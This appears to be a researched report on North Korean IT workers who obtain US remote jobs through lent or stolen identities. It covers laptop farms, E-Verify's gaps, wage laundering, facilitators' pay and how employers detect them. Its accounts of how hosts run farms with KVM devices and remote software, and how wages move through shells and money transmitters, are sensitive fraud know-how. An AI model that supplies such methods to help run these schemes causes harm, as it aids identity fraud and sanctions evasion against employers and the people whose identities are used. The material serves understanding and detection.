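*US Government Hired a North Korean IT Worker, FBI Investigating* (Alger, August 2026) reported that an unidentified federal agency had hired a North Korean remote worker. The worker may have been a contractor. Seol (2026), writing in Korean for iNews24, quotes an FBI official as saying only that the person was working for the federal government. Seol also relays Federal News Network's view that a remote contract was possible because direct employees undergo extensive background checks. Neither report gives the name the worker used, so the case can't yet be counted as a rented identity.

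### What facilitators are now paid to do

The Georgia lenders provided a name, a physical presence and an address together. North Korean workers now pay Americans for such services separately. The services listed in the FBI's October 2026 notice include appearing on camera or in interviews, taking urine tests, being fingerprinted, verifying fraudulent identities, giving access to personal social-media or professional-networking accounts, shipping packages, and keeping work devices online at home.

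An established account helps at the earliest stage of hiring, when an employer may look up the applicant and be suspicious of a new professional profile with few contacts. The FBI says workers pay to use facilitators' accounts and apply for jobs with them because the accounts often contain years of legitimate activity. The worker can then back an invented résumé with a real person's online history.

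North Korean teams also hire freelancers to do job interviews, so the person interviewed may be neither the person lending the identity nor the one who will do the work. A fourth person, an American, could take the urine test. An employer that checks each stage carefully but separately might approve several people under one name.

The FBI says North Korean workers recruit helpers by posting fake openings on well-known job boards, often for freelance work with simple duties such as attending an interview for someone else or receiving laptops. The workers look for people under financial stress. Some have discussed where to find such Americans online, and have sought out those likely to follow instructions without asking questions if paid.

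The FBI attributes the growth in paid help to workers wanting to avoid improved detection, recover from law-enforcement disruption and hold more jobs at once. If the first reason is right, better checks on forged documents have increased the demand for willing Americans. The FBI's notice is good evidence that all these tasks occur, but it reveals little about which are common, because it says that dozens of teams hire facilitators without saying how many buy each service.

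### What E-Verify compares

The main American check on the right to work begins with Form I-9, which every employer must complete for each new employee. The employee declares a right to work and presents documents, and the employer must judge whether the documents appear genuine and relate to that person.

An employer enrolled in E-Verify, the federal government's online system, then enters the details from the form. The system first compares the name, date of birth and Social Security number with Social Security records. For non-citizens and some naturalised citizens, it also searches immigration records. If the details match and the records show a right to work, the employer gets the result "Employment Authorized", usually at once.

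DHS OIG's *USCIS Needs to Improve Its Electronic Employment Eligibility Verification Process* (2021), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, shows that E-Verify provides photographs for only some identity documents. When a new employee presents a US passport, a green card or a work permit, E-Verify retrieves the photograph on file, and the employer decides whether it is "reasonably identical" to the one on the document. E-Verify can check a driving licence's details against state records, but at the time of the audit it had no access to the states' photographs. About 54% of people used a licence to prove their identity in the 2019 fiscal year.

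E-Verify can confirm that a document matches the government's records, but it leaves the employer to establish that the document belongs to the person presenting it. The Migration Policy Institute's *Employment Verification* calls this the system's main shortcoming and says it was still unsolved in 2025.

A real person's name, used with that person's consent, passes an employer's checks as it does other enrolment checks. Vong was a citizen and the passport was his own. If the Virginia company ran his details through E-Verify, as federal rules require of many contractors, a result of "Employment Authorized" would have been correct.

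Employers can now complete all of this without meeting the employee in person. In July 2023, the Department of Homeland Security's *Optional Alternative 1 to the Physical Document Examination* (2023) authorised a remote procedure, only for employers in good standing with E-Verify. The employer examines copies of the documents and then holds a live video call with the person presenting them, according to *Remote Examination of Documents* by US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the agency that runs E-Verify. A newer version, E-Verify+, lets the employee fill in the form online, but the employer must still review the documents in real time, either in person or by live video, according to Bloomberg Law's *E-Verify+ Transforms Employment Eligibility Verification*.

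A lender can join the video call, as Vong did with the chief executive. The call would be more useful if the technical interviewer also attended.

### How often E-Verify clears the wrong person

The best-known estimate of E-Verify's error rate comes from *Findings of the E-Verify Program Evaluation* (2009), which the research company Westat produced for the government. It covered about 1.7 million cases from April to June 2008. It estimated that 6.2% of them involved unauthorised workers, and that E-Verify wrongly cleared about 54% of those workers, mainly because they had used the details of someone authorised to work. On those figures, the system cleared roughly 56,000 unauthorised workers in three months.

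The 54% is an estimate from a model. Evaluators usually couldn't determine a worker's true status, so they combined E-Verify's records with assumptions drawn from census data, labour statistics and immigration experts. Other plausible assumptions gave results from 37% to 64%. The estimate also dates from 2009. Westat's *Evaluation of the Accuracy of E-Verify Findings* (2012) repeated that about half of unauthorised workers got through by fraud, but it cited the earlier estimate and did not make a new one.

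Even a current version of that number would not measure the risk from rented identities. It covers everyone who used another person's details, with or without the owner's consent, and some of those people had forged documents that a careful employer might have rejected. The same evaluation found that E-Verify initially cleared about 99.2% of people who had the right to work, which is a better guide to a lender like Vong. When a citizen lends their identity, E-Verify would be checking true details, so it should clear them about as often as any other citizen's.

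The inspector general's 2021 audit also found that, in the 2019 fiscal year, E-Verify cleared about 280,000 non-citizens, or 9% of those it processed, without the photograph comparison or the manual review that should have replaced it. Because of system errors, it also cleared about 613,000 people without confirming that their licences or state identity cards existed and were valid. These are counts of missed checks and can't be read as counts of fraud, because most of the people may have been entitled to work. USCIS accepted all ten of the audit's recommendations, including one to explore getting licence photographs from the states.

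Employers contribute to the problem too. Westat found that they referred only 7% of cases for further review when the name E-Verify returned differed from the one they had entered. Government staff told the evaluators that some employers submitted cases they strongly believed were fraudulent, so that the system would be responsible for ending the worker's employment. If the system cleared the worker, the employer could end up keeping someone it had suspected of fraud from the start.

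The FBI still recommends E-Verify. Its October 2026 notice says that using the system, requiring a US passport or several forms of identification, or verifying people's identity live can "raise friction" for North Korean workers. This is compatible with the error rates because the advice appears in a passage about forged documents for stolen identities, where the measures are useful. A thief who forges a passport in someone else's name with his own picture risks a mismatch when E-Verify retrieves the original photograph. With a forged driving licence, the employer would have had no official photograph to compare at the time of the audit, which is a good reason to prefer the passport.

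The system also causes few problems for honest applicants. Since it stops perhaps half of one kind of fraud, it is worth using, as long as the employer doesn't treat a pass as proof of who will do the job. The Migration Policy Institute reports that only 14% of US employers took part in June 2025.

When the lender is willing, extra checks mostly add appointments, since the lender has to find the passport, join the call and perhaps travel to a test. This may put off someone who expected to do nothing for the money, and the checks give the employer more images and records to compare later. They would not have kept Vong off the FAA contract, because he showed his own passport on a live call.

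## How a laptop farm works

A company that hires a remote employee usually sends out a laptop set up for its own network and expects the employee to work on it. A developer in China working under an American's name therefore needs someone in the United States to accept the laptop, which must also connect from the country where the developer claims to live.

A laptop farm provides an address for companies' devices and a US internet connection for reaching companies' networks. The FBI warned in May 2024 that American facilitators were providing both, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme that generated* (2025). A private home suits the purpose because remote employees normally work from home. It can also receive the employer's laptop, whereas a residential proxy can only imitate a household's internet connection.

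The delivery address doesn't have to be in the state where the worker claims to live. In a Massachusetts indictment of Zhenxing Wang and eight others, the Justice Department (2025) described a worker who called himself "Thomas H.", claimed to live in California and supplied a forged California driving licence. He had the company ship his laptop to New Jersey. Another worker, "William D.", claimed to live in Georgia and had a different company ship his laptop to New York.

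Hosts send some laptops abroad. Christina Chapman, who ran the Arizona farm, sent 49 laptops and other devices overseas, several to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. *Arizona woman in North Korean IT workers scheme sentenced to 8.5 years* (Gerut, 2025) lists China, Pakistan, the United Arab Emirates and Nigeria as destinations. A worker who has the laptop doesn't need a host to keep it running, but loses the host's internet connection and would find it harder to return the laptop when the job ends.

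### From delivery to return

The Massachusetts indictment describes what happened to one laptop almost day by day. The laptop belonged to a California defence contractor, called Company C in the indictment, and was for an employee using the stolen identity of "Christopher M." A Californian whom prosecutors called Individual B hosted it. Kejia Wang, who managed the hosts from New Jersey, texted the instructions.

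The parcel reached Individual B on about 21 February 2024. Within two days, Wang had sent the login details, told Individual B to switch the laptop on, and asked for screenshots. He said not to install remote-access software yet. On 12 March he told Individual B to connect the laptop to a particular KVM device, hardware that passes keyboard, video and mouse signals so that someone can control a computer from a distance. Individual B installed remote-access software on 30 March. The contractor fired "Christopher M." on 3 April, and the next day Wang told Individual B to send the laptop back.

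The job lasted about six weeks, and none of the host's tasks required knowledge of software development. The company gave login details to the supposed employee, who passed them to the manager, who passed them to the host. The host could then log in as the employee from a house in the right country.

Between set-up and return, the main task is to keep the laptop switched on and online. This can be steady work when there are many machines. The Record reported that Chapman let workers connect to companies' networks daily.

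Hosts also return laptops after a dismissal. In September 2022, about a week after another company dismissed a worker called "Wandee C.", Kejia Wang told Zhenxing Wang to return the laptop to the company's offices in Massachusetts. The indictment doesn't include an explanation, but returning a laptop gives a company one less reason to look for a former employee.

Hosts may find it difficult to stop. The FBI warned in October 2026 that North Korean workers had used threats of violence to try to make Americans continue. Greig (2026), in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million*, reported from the same notice that the workers have also paid other facilitators to go to hosts' homes and intimidate them.

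### How the worker controls the laptop

Remote desktop software on the employer's laptop sends an image of the screen to a computer elsewhere and carries out the keystrokes and mouse movements that come back. Many companies use such programs for technical support, but in a laptop farm the host or worker installs one without the employer's permission.

A KVM device lets the worker see and control the laptop over the internet without installing a remote-access program on it. The host connects the device where a screen, keyboard and mouse would go. According to the indictment, hosts sometimes used both a KVM device and a remote-access program on the same laptop. The FBI has also found workers buying separate laptops and using them to control the employer's.

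With each method, the employer's laptop stays on the host's internet connection, so its location alone won't reveal that someone is controlling it remotely. The employer can still look for signs of remote control.

The worker may be further away than the host realises. According to the FBI, a worker's own device can be several connections away from the employer's laptop. If the North Korean team has passed the job to a freelancer in Pakistan or Nigeria, the host could be keeping a computer running for someone unknown to both the host and the employer.

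### One house in Arizona

One host can handle dozens of laptops. When agents searched Chapman's home in October 2023, they seized more than 90. She had attached notes recording which company owned each one and which identity went with it. Fortune (2025) reported that she helped the workers for three years and at one point had so much work that she hired two assistants.

The notes were necessary because a mistake could have connected a worker to the wrong company under the wrong name. The operation used 68 stolen identities, fewer than the number of laptops in the house, so it presumably used some of them for more than one job at the same time.

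Agents found only some of the laptops that had passed through her address. The ones they found, plus the 49 devices she sent abroad, total about 140, less than half the number of companies that hired workers through the scheme. Some of the other laptops had probably gone back to employers, and some jobs may never have involved a laptop at her address.

The companies included an aerospace manufacturer, a carmaker and a major television network. The workers also tried to get jobs at two US government agencies but mostly failed. A single large farm like this is simple to run because one person knows where everything is, but easy to shut down. One search removed more than 90 laptops.

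### A manager and several hosts

Kejia Wang supervised at least five facilitators who together hosted hundreds of company computers in their homes, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. The scheme ran from about 2021 to October 2024 and placed workers at more than 100 companies.

Wang used his own house partly to receive laptops and pass them on to other hosts. Carriers delivered hundreds of packages there between June 2022 and June 2024. The packages contained laptops and other items and were addressed to people who didn't live at the house. Wang kept track of how many laptops each host had, which companies owned them, and how much money each host brought in.

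Wang also set up an American business in January 2021, because a manager of a technology company in North Korea told him to create one through which the North Korean company's employees could get work. That shell company and others made the workers look like staff of legitimate American firms and received some of their pay.

Hosts helped to find more hosts. In 2024, Individual B recruited two other Californians, a sibling and an active-duty member of the US military with a secret-level security clearance. The FBI says North Korean workers seek out serving military personnel to host laptops.

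A manager with several addresses could keep one employer's laptops in separate homes, as happened with Company C. On about 7 December 2023, workers using the names "Lan Duc N." and "William D." applied to the contractor, and a third, using the name "Christopher M.", applied in January. The contractor hired all three as software engineers. Their laptops ended up in homes in New Jersey, New York and California, so the contractor would not have seen three new employees working from the same house. Prosecutors did not say whether Wang had planned it that way.

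The group also reused names. "Lan Duc N." had worked for a Massachusetts semiconductor distributor until about two weeks before applying to Company C, and the same host, Zhenxing Wang, kept the laptop for both jobs. Losing a job therefore didn't necessarily stop the group from using an identity again.

### Smaller farms

Matthew Knoot ran a much smaller farm from his homes in Nashville between July 2022 and August 2023. At least four companies sent him laptops, all addressed to "Andrew M.", whose identity the group had stolen. Knoot installed remote desktop software so a North Korean in China could do the work, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*. The farm ended when the FBI searched his home.

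Erick Prince hosted laptops at homes in New York and helped at least three North Korean workers get jobs between June 2020 and August 2024. He also ran a company, Taggcar, which supplied American businesses with "certified" technology workers. He knew these workers were outside the United States and using false or stolen identities. Taggcar's clients had an American supplier to contact and an American address for their laptops.

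The wider group obtained work from at least 64 companies, but this number doesn't measure the size of Prince's farm. The Justice Department's *Two North Korean Nationals and Three Facilitators Indicted for Multi-Year Fraudulent Remote* alleges that a co-defendant, Emanuel Ashtor, ran another laptop farm at his home in North Carolina. Ashtor was still awaiting trial in May 2026.

One job in this case allegedly involved a lent identity. According to the indictment, as reported by The Hacker News (2025), Jin Sung-il, a North Korean, applied to an American technology company in June 2021 as Pedro Alonso, a Mexican national, with Alonso's consent. Jin gave one of Prince's New York addresses and got the job at $120,000 a year. If the allegation is correct, three different people supplied the name, the address and the work. Alonso was in Dutch custody awaiting extradition in May 2026.

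### The Ohio and Texas cases

The newest case is an Ohio indictment that the Justice Department (2026) announced on 13 October. Prosecutors allege that North Korean workers and their helpers obtained jobs at more than 70 companies from 2019 to about July 2025. The indictment charges two Americans, Michael Bostelle of Pennsylvania and Juan Pena of Texas, along with ten people in China and two defendants whose names remain sealed. The court has not yet ruled on the charges.

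*DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* (Otto, 2026) describes how the Americans allegedly divided the work. Trey Nolte, an Ohio man whom prosecutors named as a co-conspirator but did not charge, kept about two dozen company laptops online and installed remote-access software on them. Pena hosted laptops at his home under various names. Bostelle supplied his own name and a fraudulent driving licence to help a worker get a job. Greig adds that Nolte recruited Bostelle and sent packages to China.

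Two dozen laptops would make Nolte's farm about a quarter the size of Chapman's. As in the Prince case, the total number of companies covers several years and several people, so it is weak evidence of how many laptops were in one house at a time.

The department announced the results of a series of Texas raids on the same day. Between 21 and 25 September 2026, the FBI searched or took other action at more than 40 homes that it knew or suspected to be laptop farms. It seized about 187 laptops and KVM devices, about 100 of them in North Texas. The department did not answer when Greig asked whether the Ohio charges were connected to these raids. Prosecutors announced no arrests over the Texas seizures, according to Texas Public Radio's *FBI raids North Texas homes for alleged role in North Korean laptop* (2026).

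In a statement carried by North Texas e-News' *Operation Lonestar Roundup dismantles North Korean IT worker network used to penetrate* (2026), the head of the FBI's Dallas office said that each seized laptop potentially represented one company that had hired a North Korean worker. The seizure total of 187 includes KVM devices as well as laptops, so it is not a count of companies.

### Are the farms getting smaller?

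In its October 2026 notice, the FBI said that North Korean workers had recently switched to using more farms with fewer laptops at each, to avoid "single points of failure". Figures from four sets of searches allow a rough comparison.

| Search | Sites | Seized | Average per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman's home, October 2023 | 1 | More than 90 laptops | More than 90 |
| Wang investigation, October 2024 | 8 | More than 70 laptops and remote-access devices | About 9 |
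| Searches in 14 states, June 2025 | 21 | About 137 laptops | About 6.5 |
| Texas, September 2026 | More than 40 | About 187 laptops and KVM devices | Fewer than 5 |

The totals the Justice Department announced for June 2025, 29 sites searched and about 200 computers seized, almost certainly include eight sites searched in October 2024. The FBI searched only 21 premises in June 2025. Adding the eight earlier sites gives exactly 29, and adding the devices seized there gives just over 200. Using the announced totals for June 2025 would therefore count those eight sites twice.

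After that correction, the average falls each time, as we would expect from the FBI's statement. The comparison should not start with Chapman's house, because it was one of the largest operations ever charged and would make the decline look far steeper than it probably was.

The other three averages have problems too. The 2025 average counts only laptops, while those for 2024 and 2026 include other devices. If a third of the Texas devices were KVMs, for example, the homes would have averaged only about three laptops each. But some of the Texas homes were only suspected farms and may have had no devices. If 12 of the 40 homes were empty, the other 28 would have averaged 6.7 devices, and the decline since June 2025 would disappear.

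The FBI also chose the sites differently. The 2024 searches were part of an investigation into one managed group, while the 2025 searches came from investigations in three court districts. If agents became better at finding small farms, the average would fall even if the farms had not changed. The seizures fit the FBI's account but can't confirm it. The account is still credible because the bureau has investigated many of these teams and can see how they distribute their laptops.

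With smaller farms, the workers lose fewer devices in each search. At the Texas average, agents would have to search about 20 homes to seize as many devices as they took from Chapman's. But the workers have to recruit, pay and supervise more hosts, any of whom might go to the police.

According to Otto, CrowdStrike, a security company that helped the FBI with the Texas operation, thinks taking down a laptop farm will probably have only a limited effect, mostly in the area where it happens. Its head of counter-adversary operations, Adam Meyers, argued that the raids are still worthwhile because they force the North Koreans to spend money on rebuilding. The raids could force that spending without doing lasting damage, especially if hosts are cheap to replace.

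### What it costs employers

An employer that discovers a stranger on its network has to find out what that person could access, check its devices and systems, and often pay lawyers. The Massachusetts indictment gives these costs for three companies, and in each case they were higher than the wages the company had paid.

| Employer | Workers hired | Wages paid | Repair, legal and other losses |
|---|---|---|---|
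| Company A, software developer | 1 | About $199,000 | About $282,000 |
| Company C, defence contractor | 3 | About $77,000 | About $106,000 |
| Company D, online media company | 1 | About $31,000 | About $64,000 |

The companies generally got software work for the wages they paid, but they needed the repairs only because they had hired these workers. Company D had employed "Wandee C." for only about five months, so even a short hire can be expensive.

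These three companies may not be typical. Prosecutors put the losses from the whole Wang scheme at $3 million or more across over 100 companies, or about $30,000 each on average. Auditing and repairs cost Knoot's four known victims more than $500,000, or about $125,000 each, but the average in the Prince case was about $16,000. Some companies may have done little checking or never reported their costs, so none of these averages is a reliable estimate of what another employer would pay.

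The most serious loss in the Wang case was at Company C, a contractor that develops equipment and technologies that use artificial intelligence. Zhenxing Wang installed two remote desktop programs on the laptop of "Lan Duc N." on about 19 January 2024. Between then and 2 April, someone overseas used the laptop, which stayed in New Jersey, to download technical data from the contractor's servers. Some of the files carried markings under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the US rules that control exports of military technology.

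An employer may lose data even when nobody sets out to steal a particular file. The FBI says that North Korean workers almost always take data, because most of them have to record their screens so that their superiors can track their work. The recordings are on the worker's own device, so the employer can't delete them even after getting the laptop back.

Employees with access to money can steal it. In a separate case in Georgia, prosecutors charged four North Koreans over the theft of cryptocurrency from two companies, one in Atlanta and one in Serbia. They allege that one man took about $175,000 in February 2022 and that another took about $740,000 the next month by altering his employer's code. Prosecutors did not mention a laptop farm, but a worker using one could have the same kind of access.

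According to Otto's account of the FBI's notice, some fired workers have threatened their former managers or used stolen data to demand payment. They have also sent paid helpers to intimidate companies in person.

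## How the wages move and what lenders are paid

Employers usually pay remote workers by direct deposit into an account the worker specifies. Someone working under another person's name therefore needs an account that the payroll department will accept and a way to move the money on, often to China. The account may belong to the lender, to a stranger who uses a money-transfer company, or to a shell company.

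### From payroll to a bank abroad

Wages paid into an account in the lender's own name attract little attention because the name matches the payroll, but the worker has to trust the lender to pass the money on. In the Georgia case, wages went into such accounts, and the vast majority of the money ended up with the overseas workers, according to the Justice Department. Thirteen companies paid Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong, the Maryland nail salon worker, more than $970,000, and the Justice Department reported that he sent portions of the pay from one of them overseas.

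Christina Chapman handled wages paid under dozens of stolen names. The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* records that companies deposited workers' wages directly into her accounts and that she forged payroll cheques in the stolen names. She then transferred the proceeds.

With a money transmitter, the wages can bypass both the lender and the host. The Justice Department's *United States of America v. Kejia Wang* traces the pay from several jobs in the scheme that Wang managed from New Jersey. The worker called "Thomas H." gave his employer details for an account at an American bank. They were linked to a money-transfer account that someone in Taiwan had registered, which received about $199,000 in wages between January 2023 and May 2024. Wages for "Wandee C." went to an account that someone in the United Arab Emirates had registered for a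 consultancy. The employers saw a US bank and did not know about the link. A Justice Department indictment in Missouri describes workers setting up similar accounts to collect their pay and send it to banks in China.

Wages also moved through Wang's shell companies, Hopana Tech and Tony WKJ. They looked like software firms that supplied engineers, so clients had a reason to pay the firm rather than the worker. From May 2021 to August 2023, American companies paid about $1.64 million into Tony WKJ's account with one money transmitter. Wang sent about $884,000 of this abroad in 58 transfers to a trading company's account in Dubai and to technology companies in Shenyang, the Chinese city where he had met his partners.

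He moved about another $630,000 to his personal accounts and sent about $208,000 from one of them to people overseas, so the $630,000 was not all profit. Hopana Tech's bank account similarly received about $465,000 and sent about $376,000, in 12 transfers, to Shenyang companies and an associate's account in Hong Kong.

One money transmitter came close to discovering the arrangement. In September 2023, about two weeks after clients began paying into a new Tony WKJ account, an employee of the transmitter asked Wang about a deposit in the name of "Wandee C." Wang, who had a strong reason to lie, replied that Tony WKJ had hired this engineer and then outsourced him to the client. The account kept receiving money until August 2024, by which time it had taken in about $353,000.

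Wages don't stay in these accounts for long. The Wang scheme brought in more than $5 million, but investigators found only tens of thousands of dollars in the 29 connected accounts they seized, according to the Justice Department. The FBI says North Korean workers change bank accounts unusually often, partly because providers keep closing them.

A worker may need a lender or a forged document twice, once to get the job and again to get paid, because each new account may require another KYC check. In the Ohio case, prosecutors allege that Michael Bostelle and Juan Pena helped workers use fake documents to verify bank accounts, Greig reported. Prosecutors also allege that Trey Nolte, whom they have not charged, moved more than $320,000 through accounts opened under false names, according to Otto.

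### Records left in other people's names

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and the Social Security Administration record the wages under the name on the payroll, as they do with the farmworkers' borrowed documents. Employment checks can also leave a false record with the Department of Homeland Security.

In Matthew Knoot's case, companies paid more than $250,000 for work by "Andrew M.", and the Justice Department says that most or all of it was falsely reported in the real Andrew M.'s tax and Social Security records. The Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme That Generated Income* describes the same kind of false reporting for Oleksandr Didenko's customers. Prosecutors in Ohio allege false employment records in the names of more than 25 people. According to Chapman's indictment, as quoted by Good Morning America, the scheme caused false information to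 reach Homeland Security on more than 100 occasions.

These records can do harm long after the job has ended. Citing the prosecutors' sentencing memo, Gerut reported that one person whose identity Chapman's scheme used was refused unemployment benefit because a worker was using their Social Security number, which made them appear employed.

A willing lender risks some of the same trouble. The people Horton studied, who lent their identities to farmworkers, could gain from the extra earnings on their records, but a developer's salary is much larger and may come from several companies at once. Employers normally withhold income tax from employees' wages but not from payments to contractors, so a lender could owe tax on money that went to China. The lender would also find it hard to correct the record without explaining who had done the work. Prosecutors have not said what tax bills, if any,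 the Georgia men received.

### What facilitators received

The Georgia case offers the best evidence of what lenders earn, but their shares have to be inferred. The court ordered Alexander Travis to forfeit $193,265, Jason Salazar $409,876 and Audricus Phagnasay $681,926. These sums total $1,285,067, which matches the Justice Department's figure of about $1.28 million for salaries from the whole scheme. Each forfeiture therefore appears to be the total salary that companies paid in that man's name, although the department did not say so. The sums are far larger than the payments that prosecutors traced to the men, so they can't be the men's own pay.

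The table compares those payments with the wages, and adds four cases in which the facilitators worked mainly with stolen or false identities.

| Facilitator | Main services | Payment | Wages in the scheme | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travis | Name, employment checks, hosting | At least $51,397 | $193,265 (inferred) | About 27% |
| Salazar | Name, employment checks, hosting | At least $4,500 | $409,876 (inferred) | About 1% |
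| Phagnasay | Name, employment checks, hosting | At least $3,450 | $681,926 (inferred) | About 0.5% |
| Wang group, six people | Management, hosting, shell companies, moving wages | Nearly $700,000 | More than $5 million | About 14% |
| Prince | Hosting, supplying workers through his company | $89,000 | More than $943,069 | About 9% |
| Knoot | Hosting | $15,100 | More than $250,000 | About 6% |
| Chapman | Hosting, moving wages | $176,850 | About $17.1 million | About 1% |

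The Georgia shares are minimums, because prosecutors stated each payment as "at least" some amount. If they missed any payments in cash or cryptocurrency, the true shares were higher. Erick Prince's 9% is a share of the wages from the whole scheme, which had other facilitators, so he probably received more than 9% of the pay from the jobs he handled himself.

The Wang group's 14% was divided very unevenly among its members. The court ordered Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang to forfeit $600,000 they had received for their work. That leaves less than $100,000, or about 2% of the wages, for the other four people. Kejia Wang sent one host about $18,700 and another about $36,500 over roughly a year, which comes to about $1,700 and $3,000 a month. He labelled most of the payments as being for laptops in New York or California, and one as "November Electric", so the money also had to cover some of the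 hosts' costs.

Most people who provided only a home or a name received a few per cent of the wages or less. The higher shares went mostly to people who ran companies or managed others. For comparison, the IRS described an unrelated fraud in which a woman allegedly kept 10% of the money she collected in her accounts and sent the rest abroad.

Travis does not fit this pattern. He had the smallest salary total of the three Georgia lenders but received by far the largest payment, although all three provided much the same services. He may have bargained better, or investigators may have found more of his payments. Phagnasay's $3,450 came from at least ten jobs, so he averaged no more than about $345 per job. Three lenders with such different results are too few to establish a going rate. The Paris couriers' rent of about 36% of earnings, and the splits that AlgorithmWatch heard about, come from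 markets where the lender often receives the pay first.

### What a renter can expect to earn

A simple model shows how these costs compare with the wages. The renter's expected return from one job is

**(w(1 − s) − f) / h − c**

where *w* is the monthly wage, *s* the lender's share, *f* a fixed monthly fee, such as the cost of hosting a laptop, *h* the chance of losing the job in any given month, and *c* the cost of getting started.

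Suppose the job pays $8,000 a month and the lender takes 25%. The renter keeps $6,000, or $5,700 after a monthly fee of $300. If the renter has a 20% chance of losing the job each month, the job lasts five months on average and brings in $28,500, or $27,500 after a start-up cost of $1,000. The table changes one of these values at a time.

| Change | Expected return |
|---|---|
| None | $27,500 |
| Start-up cost doubles to $2,000 | $26,500 |
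| Monthly fee doubles to $600 | $26,000 |
| Lender's share rises to 50% | $17,500 |
| Monthly chance of losing the job doubles to 40% | $13,250 |
| Lender's share falls to 1% | $37,100 |

In this example, detecting the renter sooner matters much more than making the enrolment check more expensive to pass. The check would have to add $14,250 to the start-up cost to reduce the renter's profit as much as doubling the monthly chance of losing the job would. Even if every job ended after a month, the renter would make $4,700. The renter would lose money only if the employer discovered the substitution before the first payday.

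This result depends on the enrolment check raising the renter's costs but not stopping the application. If the check rejected half of all attempts, and the renter spent $1,000 on each, the expected return per attempt would fall to $13,250, the same as if the rate of detection doubled. The case for putting continuing checks first is therefore strongest when a willing lender can pass the enrolment check, as Vong did.

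The model also assumes that the chance of losing the job is the same every month, although a new employee may face more scrutiny than an established one, and that the employer pays for the month in which the job ends. It assumes the renter has one job, does the work personally, and assigns no value to their time. A team that passes the job to a freelancer would have to subtract the freelancer's pay, and a team that reuses the same name for another job would spread the start-up cost across both. The model leaves out fines and prison, which are unlikely for a worker in China but a real risk for a lender in California.

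The values are illustrative but fairly close to the available evidence. They imply total wages of $40,000 per job. The Wang scheme brought in about $50,000 per affected company, Chapman's about $55,000, and Knoot's about $62,500. Some companies hired more than one worker, so the averages per job would be somewhat lower. The start-up cost is close to the figure of about $1,060 per identity in Didenko's accounts.

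The four jobs that prosecutors described in most detail in the Justice Department paper on Wang were much more lucrative. They paid about $12,000 a month and lasted just over eight months on average. The renter's expected return would be more than $70,000 with the same share and costs. But these jobs brought in about twice the scheme's average per company, so prosecutors had probably chosen some of the larger ones. The indictment of Zhenxing Wang gave a lower wage total for one of the four, about $31,000 instead of $58,000, but the monthly average is above $11,000 with either figure.

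One job at $8,000 a month would not meet a North Korean worker's $10,000 quota, which helps explain why many hold several jobs. SecurityWeek, citing an indictment, reported that their companies also held "socialism competitions" with rewards for the highest earners.

### Why neither side can enforce the bargain

The model assumes that everyone pays what they promised, but no court will enforce an agreement to deceive an employer. A lender or renter who went to the police would have to confess to a crime, so each depends on the other wanting the arrangement to continue.

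Lenders have an advantage over renters because a bank or platform will normally deal with the person whose identity is on file. A lender may therefore be able to recover an account that the renter has been using. A lender who receives the wages, as Vong did, can keep them, and one who hosts the laptop can switch it off.

The renter has the advantage when the wages don't go to the lender. Kejia Wang's hosts could see the laptops but not necessarily the salaries, and they had to wait for him to pay them. Someone who has already handed over a document or passed a drug test has even less to bargain with. Buyers can lose money too, as AlgorithmWatch's reporters did when they paid for an account they never received. Software that releases access and payment at the same time might protect a one-off sale, but a rental depends on both sides keeping their promises for months.

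Frequent payments reduce a host's risk of going unpaid. Wang made 19 payments to one host and 22 to the other in about a year, so neither had to work for many weeks before being paid. If he had stopped paying, he might have lost the use of their homes, and with it the wages from the laptops there.

In the same model, a lender who controls the wages can steal one month's pay, *w*, and end the arrangement, or cooperate and receive *sw* a month for an average of 1/*h* months. Cooperation pays more only if the lender's share, *s*, is greater than the monthly chance of losing the job, *h*. In the example, the lender can take $8,000 now or expect $10,000 over time, so cooperation pays more. If the chance of losing the job doubles, cooperation is worth only $5,000 and stealing pays more. Faster detection therefore makes the lender less trustworthy as well as shortening the job.

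Salazar and Phagnasay apparently did not empty the accounts in their names, since most of the money reached the workers. By this reasoning they should have, because they were receiving about 1% or less. Prosecutors have not explained why they didn't. The two may have lacked the passwords or not known how much was coming in. The calculation also leaves out loyalty and fear.

Fear may be important. Some laptop hosts have faced threats and home visits, and the FBI also describes threats of physical violence to demand payments. Some facilitators threatened companies in person after the companies removed accounts connected to the workers, according to a passage Greig quotes from the FBI's notice.

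The lender is much easier to threaten than the renter, because the renter uses the lender's real name and often their home address, while the lender may know the renter only as a voice or a username. Vong knew his contact as "William James". The FBI has not published the number of threats or said whether anyone carried them out, so it is unclear how often intimidation keeps lenders in the arrangement. The FBI advises people who fear for their safety to call the emergency services, but a lender who calls may have to explain why they are keeping a stranger's work laptop at home.

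## How employers and platforms detect a rented identity

A renter earns much less if caught early, but employers rarely find direct proof that someone is using a borrowed name. More often they find indirect signs, such as an unfamiliar program on a laptop, a login from the wrong country or a new developer who never turns the camera on. Most people who show any one of these signs are using their own identity.

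### What an employer can observe

The company's own laptop can provide the most direct evidence. Someone abroad has to control it through remote desktop software, a KVM device or a second computer, and each may leave traces. The FBI says North Korean workers also often download programs unrelated to their jobs. *The Threat of North Korean IT Workers* (Chukwu, 2026) recommends checking for virtual cameras too, which are programs that feed video into a meeting from a source other than the webcam. But honest staff use virtual cameras for novelty backgrounds, let technicians connect remotely to fix faults, and use KVM devices to share one keyboard between two computers, and developers often install unusual programs.

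Employers can check where a worker's network connection appears to come from. *US raids laptop farms used to funnel $3 million to North Korea* (Woollacott, 2026) describes workers using proxies and virtual private networks (VPNs), which route traffic through a server elsewhere, to appear to be in the United States. Honest staff can also appear in unexpected places, because they travel and many employers require them to use a VPN. Simultaneous sessions from two distant places are more suspicious, though an honest employee could produce them by using a VPN on only one of two devices. A normal location proves little if the laptop is in a host's home and the worker controls it remotely.

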